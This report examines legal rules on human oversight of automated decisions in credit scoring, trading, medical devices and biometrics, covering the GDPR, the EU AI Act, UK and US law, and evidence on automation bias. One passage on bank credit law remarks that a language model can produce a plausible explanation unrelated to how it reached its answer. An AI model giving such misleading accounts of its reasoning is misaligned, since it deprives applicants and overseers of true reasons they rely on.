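Circuit breakers act only after prices have moved a long way, so they cannot replace limits at each firm. The fall of about 4% during Citigroup's mistaken sale would not have triggered a market-wide halt under the American thresholds. Knight's errors, which pushed some shares up and others down, would not have triggered one either. Halts can also add to confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares in them were not trading.

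Harmful interactions between trading programs are harder to stop when they develop slowly. If many firms used similar AI models and all sold the same shares over several days, the price might never fall fast enough to trigger a halt. Each firm's annual self-assessment could also find nothing wrong, because it would cover only that firm's programs. A regulator or exchange would have to compare trading across firms to detect the pattern.

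## Credit and other automated decisions about individuals

Data protection law in the EU and Britain protects the person affected by a decision, whereas the limits on a trading program protect the firm, its broker and the market. Under that law, the person can often request a human review.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that software takes alone. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the article applies only if three conditions hold:

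1. There is a decision about the person. The court reads this term broadly.
2. The decision rests "solely" on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or finances.
3. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

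The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, must meet further conditions.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The court expects a national law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same rights. When an exception applies, human judgement therefore comes after the decision and only if the person asks for it.

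Lenders and regulators can disagree about when automation is "necessary" for a contract. A bank that receives 50,000 online applications a month can argue that it could not offer quick loans without it. Under the narrow reading in guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, and saving money on staff would not be enough to justify it.

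### When a credit score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

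If SCHUFA was right that the lender alone had made the decision, nobody could give OQ a proper explanation. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the decision.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

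The court asked whether the score was automated, not whether anyone at the bank had read it before refusing the loan. The score therefore remains subject to Article 22 even if a bank employee reviews it but nearly always follows it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores tenants for landlords or job applicants for employers.

But the court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, notes that the court relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do. Another agency could argue that the lenders it supplies give more weight to income and existing debts, and a court would have to examine how those lenders actually decide.

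The ruling still allows agencies to produce credit scores under one of the three exceptions. The German court had doubts about the national law that might have authorised SCHUFA's scores, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### The right to an explanation

A right to contest an automated refusal is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with this problem. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was good.

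An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. A formula alone is not enough, because most people could not understand it, and a detailed account of every step is not enough either.

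The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €300 more a month. This is more useful than a formula to someone deciding whether to appeal or reapply later. It is less useful for detecting discrimination, since a company could choose to mention income and leave out the effect of the applicant's address.

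A company can no longer refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. According to the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The right can take years to enforce, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer a better explanation or better reasons for withholding one. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

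### One loan refusal under Article 22

Suppose a woman in Munich applies online for an €8,000 car loan. The bank's program gets her score from a credit agency and rejects her application within seconds. Her score is low because the agency has recorded a stranger's unpaid bill under her name.

The bank's refusal meets all three conditions, since no person considered the application and losing the loan affects her significantly. The bank would probably rely on the contract exception and would have to justify automating the decision. If the bank nearly always refuses people with low scores, the score is also a decision and the agency needs its own exception, which is harder to find because she has no contract with the agency. The agency could rely on national law or her consent, or argue that the loan contract also covers its work.

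She asks the bank for human intervention and the agency for an explanation. Each normally has a month to respond. The agency tells her that the unpaid bill lowered her score. She sends proof that the debt is not hers, so the agency has to correct its record. The bank's reviewer then has to look at the new evidence and be able to approve the loan, because otherwise the review would be a formality.

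The reviewer may still refuse her, perhaps because her income fell last year. Article 22 entitles her to a new review by a person, but not to a loan. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for credit scoring, which it generally treats as high-risk.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new Articles 22A to 22D took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions.

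A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software refuse loans. The main restrictions apply when the lender uses sensitive data or relies on a list of pre-approved public interest purposes as its legal basis for using data. The lender must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

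Unlike the GDPR, the Act also defines a "solely" automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful. They could use this power to update the law as technology changes, but also to accept a fairly weak human check.

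The Act has a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if that person never looks at the results.

For everyone else, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, requires human involvement to be "active and not just a token gesture". Someone must review every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because the designer cannot change the outcome for a particular person.

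A human review after an automated decision can satisfy the right to human intervention, but it cannot count as human involvement in the original decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides who gets a higher credit limit, and a person reviews the decision only if the customer objects, so the original decision is solely automated.

The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account.

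In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, as part of a package of changes to digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text would have settled the argument about necessity in lenders' favour by letting them treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

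Member states' negotiators then dropped the change from a draft of their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states, must agree a final text with the European Parliament, and they do not appear to have adopted one by early December. Until they do, the existing Article 22 applies.

### California's test for a reviewer

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, has written a similar test into binding rules. Its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Like the ICO's draft, the regulations list what a reviewer must know, do and be able to change.

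| | ICO draft guidance | California regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Know | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret the output and use it to decide |
| Do | Consider the relevant data and factors behind every decision | Review and analyse the output and any other relevant information |
| Be able to change | The outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it | The decision, on the basis of that analysis |
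| When | Before the decision applies to the person | The definition sets no separate time |

The ICO expects reviewers to know more than California's rules require. A Californian loan officer might only need to know that a score of 580 signals a high risk of default and how much weight to give it. A British loan officer should also understand roughly how the model works and where it tends to go wrong. National Law Review predicts that California's requirement that reviewers have authority will push the work towards fairly senior staff. That would make real review expensive.

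The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties on automated decisions start a year later, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). From then, businesses that let software make significant decisions must tell people beforehand, answer questions about how they use the technology and generally let people opt out. According to National Law Review, a business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The business therefore largely chooses whether an applicant can turn to a human before or after the decision.

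California's new rules count lending as a significant decision, but the underlying privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank collects for an ordinary consumer loan. The rules may therefore matter more to employers and landlords than to banks. They also exclude government agencies, whereas the GDPR covers public bodies that use software to decide on benefits or taxes.

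### American credit law and the right to reasons

Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

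If a scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons the lender gives must be factors that the system scored. The lender must give every main reason, even if it would look odd to the applicant. There is no exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot work out why its neural network refused someone cannot lawfully use it to refuse people.

If the same applicant lived in Ohio, she would receive a notice that might cite overdue debts. A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would require the lender to name the credit agency it used. She could then get a free copy of her credit report and dispute the stranger's bill, and the agency would normally have 30 days to investigate. But no human at the lender would have to reconsider the refusal. She could only apply again, and the same program would decide.

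The American system works well for this kind of mistake. Lenders tell refused applicants the reasons or their right to request them, so applicants don't need to know any data protection law, and correcting the record should change the program's decision. The system works less well when the data are accurate but misleading. If the woman had missed three payments while she was in hospital, her record would be correct, and only a person with discretion could decide to overlook the missed payments.

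The reasons lenders give can also lack detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result, as the CJEU has suggested, would help applicants more.

### Judging the model instead of the applicant

American bank regulators require human judgement about the lending model itself. For 15 years, the main text was non-binding guidance issued in April 2011, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7.

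The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", which meant that people who understand a model but did not build it should critically examine its assumptions and limits and be able to get it changed. Under the guidance, this depended on incentives, competence and influence. For example, an analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has the wrong incentive, and one whose objections the lending department can ignore has no influence.

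For a credit model, the challengers would first ask whether the theory and data made sense. They might find that the developers had trained the model on years when unemployment was low. Once the bank was using the model, the challengers would compare its predictions with what borrowers did. If it predicted that 4% of a group would default and 9% did, they could demand a correction.

This kind of review can find patterns that are invisible in single cases. A loan officer who sees one self-employed applicant cannot tell that the model underrates self-employed people in general. But effective challenge would probably miss the stranger's bill in one woman's file, because a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about her. A bank therefore needs to check individual decisions as well as the model, but US rules require only the check on the model.

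On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

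The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). It still covers other kinds of AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The exclusion makes some sense, since methods for testing a model that outputs one number do not transfer easily to a model that writes text, but it gives banks less help with the models they understand least. Regulators planned to ask the industry for information on both technologies, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

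Despite the exclusion, a bank must follow credit law. If it let a language model refuse loans, it would have to give every refused applicant the real reasons. This could be difficult, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

### The token reviewer

One objection to Article 22 is that the word "solely" makes it easy to avoid. A bank could employ a clerk who can only click "approve", then argue that a human made each decision. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, calls the word a long-standing concern.

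Regulators do not count such a clerk as human involvement. The EU guidelines of 2018 require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. They also warn organisations not to fabricate human involvement. The ICO's draft guidance applies the same principle and recommends recording what the human did. In credit cases, under the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself can fall under Article 22 whatever the clerk does.

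These answers cover the clerk who has no power to change decisions, but a clerk who has that power and rarely uses it is a harder case. Someone who reviews 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is a strong sign that the review is a formality. But a low rate of changed decisions proves little by itself, because a good model should seldom need correcting. An investigator would need to know what the clerk looked at and how they handled cases where the model was plainly wrong.

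Few regulators will check this closely at every lender. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Britain's reform may give lenders less reason to use fake reviewers. A British lender can now legally automate most refusals if it offers the safeguards, so a fake reviewer saves it only the cost of handling complaints. In the EU, a fake reviewer could also let a lender avoid proving that an exception applies.

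Even genuine human review can leave an applicant with fewer rights. If a qualified loan officer in Munich reads the file and refuses the loan, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant has no right under Article 22 to make the bank reconsider, although she may still have a claim against the credit agency. She could be worse off with a tired loan officer than with a program whose decision she could contest. The American duty to give reasons avoids this problem because it applies whether a person or a program refuses the loan.

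## The European Union's general rule on human oversight

The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act applies to credit-scoring programs whether software or a loan officer makes the final decision. It also covers many medical devices, hiring tools and police systems, which makes it the main attempt at a single standard across sectors.

Most of the duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concern "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU safety laws, or if its use is listed in Annex III. Article 14 covers the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Neither article applies before December 2027.

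### What the provider builds and the deployer arranges

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the risks, the setting and the system's level of autonomy.

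A provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The maker of a credit-scoring program might build a screen that shows which data lowered a score, and also specify that no reviewer should handle more than 60 files a day. Specifying measures costs the provider little, since the deployer, in this case a bank, has to pay for the extra reviewers.

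The design must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples show what this could mean in practice:

| Overseers must be able to | Credit-scoring program | Software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it | Know that scores are less reliable for recent immigrants | Know which diseases it tends to miss |
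| Stay aware of automation bias | Keep reading files after a long run of sound scores | Keep checking samples after months without a mistake |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know what risk a score of 580 represents | Know that "normal" does not rule out every disease |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a loan despite a low score | Reopen a report and correct it |
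| Intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | Send all applications to staff | Send all images to radiologists |

None of these abilities requires a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. If every output needed approval, the X-ray software would be pointless, because a radiologist would still have to read every image.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That excludes a clerk who can only click "approve", but the Act sets no minimum time for a review.

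Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A large company that breaches its duties under either article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties fit a bank or a hospital better than a patient at home. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a patient who wears an AI-controlled insulin pump has no duties under Article 26. It is unclear whether the clinic that prescribed the pump does. Oversight of such a pump depends almost entirely on the manufacturer's design.

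### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 requires a human in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each reviewer accepts one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer can see that the first accepted the match, the rate could be much closer to one in ten. Even reviewers working separately tend to make the same mistakes, because a false match usually involves two people who look alike.

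The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government can therefore remove the second reviewer in cases where a mistake could lead to an arrest. Article 26 provides a weaker safeguard for searches of recorded footage by barring police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

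### Medical devices

Under the AI Act, AI is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside notified body. In practice this covers most medical AI in class IIa or above. The notified body can assess the device under the AI Act and the medical device rules together, and the manufacturer can combine much of the paperwork.

Manufacturers wanted a simpler arrangement. During negotiations over the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act, the European Parliament supported moving the AI requirements into the law on each type of product. According to MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and its position prevailed.

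The compromise in the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may then limit some provisions of the AI Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. A hospital could therefore still have to assign competent overseers to a device whose maker no longer had to meet all of Article 14. Device law requires makers to reduce the risk of user error, but it has no list of abilities like the one in Article 14, so the Commission may struggle to show that the two are equivalent.

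A separate reform, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), could go further by revising medical device law and changing the list of product laws in the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing's note *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this would make device law the primary framework. The omnibus has already done something similar for machinery, and the Commission must now write matching AI requirements into machinery law.

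Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In early December the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, but the concern is reasonable. Any software that the proposal moved into the lowest device class would no longer need outside assessment, so it would normally also cease to be high-risk under the AI Act.

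### Credit and insurance

Annex III lists programs that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those that detect fraud. It also lists programs that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car insurance and algorithmic trading are not on the list, so Article 14 would not cover a trading system like the one that caused Knight Capital's losses.

Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category, for example because they perform only a narrow preparatory task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and credit scoring nearly always involves profiling.

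Providers of credit and insurance systems assess their own compliance, including whether their human oversight measures are adequate, whereas the manufacturer of a class IIb medical device has to satisfy a notified body. An authority might not examine a credit or insurance provider's measures until something goes wrong.

The Act is meant to keep banks from having to do the same work twice. A bank fulfils its general duty to monitor a system by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, and it keeps the system's logs with the records that law already requires. The financial supervisor usually enforces the AI Act too. But the bank must still assign competent overseers. Before first using a credit or insurance system on the list, it must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights and describe how it will carry out human oversight.

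The Act partly fills the gap in Article 22 for the woman in Munich. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank will have to tell her that it uses such a system, and she can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the refusal, even if a loan officer signed it. She still cannot demand that a second person reconsider her application.

### Military and dual-use systems

The Act does not apply to AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by armed forces, private contractors or anyone else. According to the Act's preamble, national security is the responsibility of each member state, and international law is a more suitable framework for AI in military operations. European rules on human judgement over weapons therefore come from national policy and the law of war.

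Many systems have both military and civilian uses, and the Act treats them according to purpose:

- If a company sells a face recognition system to both armies and police forces, the product must comply with the Act, but an army's military use of it is exempt.
- If a civilian rescue service adopts mapping software built for an army, the software comes under the Act, and whoever puts it to civilian use must ensure that it complies.
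- If an army adopts a civilian program, its military use is exempt even if nobody alters the program.

The same software can therefore be subject to Article 14 in one use and exempt in another. A government also has a reason to describe domestic surveillance as national security, a term the Act does not define. The EU's Court of Justice has held in other cases that governments cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, so a court could reject an implausible claim. But people who do not know they were watched are unlikely to bring a case.

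### The timetable after the digital omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to National Law Review, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
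| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can limit the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III uses, including credit scoring, life and health insurance, and biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

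Systems already on the market when the rules take effect get more time to comply. If a credit-scoring program goes on sale in November 2027, its maker can keep selling that model without complying with Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline. The extra time spares companies from rebuilding products that work, but it also gives them a reason to launch just before the rules apply and to put off improvements afterwards.

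### The draft standard

Article 14 has no numbers, so a technical standard is supposed to turn it into requirements that engineers and inspectors can check. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. By early December there was no public sign of a final version.

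The draft sorts oversight measures into reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It covers how quickly a person must react, what to do about overload, and systems for which real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. A bank, for example, can easily ignore a score it has just received but may find it much harder to undo last month's refusal. For biometric systems, the draft covers technical barriers to using a match that nobody has reviewed, and ways to keep reviewers independent. It also has a section on testing for automation bias, although the Act requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it.

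StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as applying to all sectors and intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The standard is therefore unlikely to specify how many files a bank officer can properly review in a day. For now, companies can consult the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

The wider programme is late, and in October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed it up, aiming to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they can skip the final vote and defer comments to the next edition if the consultation on a draft goes well. The first edition may therefore be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

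Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists a related standard on quality management as published and the oversight standard as still in development. But iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the quality management standard as not yet harmonised under the Act, and a standard must be harmonised to give companies the legal benefit.

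### Ability to oversee and effective oversight

Critics argue that a system could meet Article 14 even if the people overseeing it catch hardly any of its mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article requires a human to be able to override the system but doesn't require one to be present. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) objects that the approach assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, although studies have found that they often do it badly.

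One reply, from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), is that the word "effectively" in Article 14 requires more than a person's presence in the decision. On this view, supervising a system well without approving each decision may protect people better than the human involvement that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came from a seminar of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and others, likewise counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe.

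This is a fair reading of the law, and it would help a regulator facing a company whose overseers had never stopped anything. But the company could not use it to work out in advance how good its oversight must be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* concedes that thresholds are hard to set when nobody can say what is "safe enough".

Responsibility for automation bias is also hard to assign. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the causes of this bias do not match the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer. For example, a reviewer may accept a wrong score because the provider's screen displays it in large red figures and because the bank, as deployer, has given her 400 files, so each company could blame the other. The article recommends that standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, which would at least give inspectors something more specific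 to check than "awareness".

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible checks ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course. In an experiment, the provider could plant known mistakes among the system's outputs and count how many the overseers caught. This would come much closer to measuring whether oversight is effective, but the result would hold only for staff with similar training and workloads, so the deployer would need to repeat the test with its own staff.

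Such tests are easier in medicine than in lending. A hospital can use old X-rays from patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed. A bank can plant an obvious error, such as a stranger's unpaid bill, but it usually cannot check whether a refusal was right, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

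## How well human review works

A reviewer who can override a system will correct some of its mistakes and overturn some of its correct answers. Whether review helps depends on which happens more often, and that depends partly on how often the system is wrong.

### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

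*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second part is the errors the reviewer added.

Suppose a program decides 10,000 loan applications, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct decisions. If the program is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 500 mistakes. The reviewer corrects 300 of them but overturns 285 correct decisions, which leaves 485 mistakes and lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.85%. If the program is wrong only 2% of the time, it makes 200 mistakes. The same reviewer corrects 120 of them but overturns 294 correct decisions, which raises the error rate from 2% to 3.74%.

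Review lowers the error rate only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently if *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). For this reviewer, the break-even value of *e* is about 4.8%. If the program improves and the reviewer doesn't, review eventually adds more mistakes than it removes. To help with the program with a 2% error rate, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of its correct decisions.

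This simple model treats all mistakes as equally bad. With the 2% program, review would still reduce total harm if the errors it removed were, on average, about two and a half times as harmful as the errors it added. That can easily be true in health insurance, where wrong refusals usually do more harm than wrong approvals.

The model also assumes that the reviewer is equally alert whatever the system's record. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people follow wrong advice more often when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So *d* may fall as *e* falls. A reviewer who relies on the same faulty data as the system, as the officers who targeted the Minab school apparently did, will also miss some errors however careful the review is.

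### People and AI compared with either alone

Many experiments test whether people do better with AI than without it. For judging a review requirement, it is more useful to test whether people with AI do better than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measurements of performance from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as most review rules expect.

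How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were right 55% of the time. Together they managed 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but their analysis did not test it.

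Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) presented a new analysis limited to generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 measurements because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap have now produced the same pattern.

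These averages undermine the common assumption that a person plus a machine must be safer than the machine alone. They don't show whether adding a person helps in any particular job, because results varied widely between experiments and a hospital or an air-defence crew may care more about a few disastrous errors than about the average score.

### Automation bias

One reason people fail to improve on good systems is automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice from the system, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Researchers first described the problem in aviation and later found it in medicine.

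In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how well radiologists review AI suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the product. They made its first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust it, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

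| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected about 46% of wrong suggestions and replaced about 18% of right ones with wrong answers. By the error formula, review at those rates would improve a system's results only if the system was wrong more than 28% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, that threshold is about 51%.

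Those figures are probably too pessimistic for a real clinic. A rating one step away from the right one may lead to the same care, and radiologists who saw so many wrong suggestions at work would probably learn to distrust the product. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap reflects help from the right ones. But wrong advice does harm by itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. It also notes that people defer more when advice is harder to check, which supports the FDA's concern about software for urgent decisions.

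Experience may protect people better than Dratsch's results suggest. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called scans unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI, but in only 23.3% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. The rate for very experienced readers did not change, but with only 30 readings in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on them.

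### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Military reviewers often have much less time than radiologists. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at its features and answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

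People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI can be worse than none, but switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The rates include all switches, so they are better evidence about reliance on AI than about automation bias.

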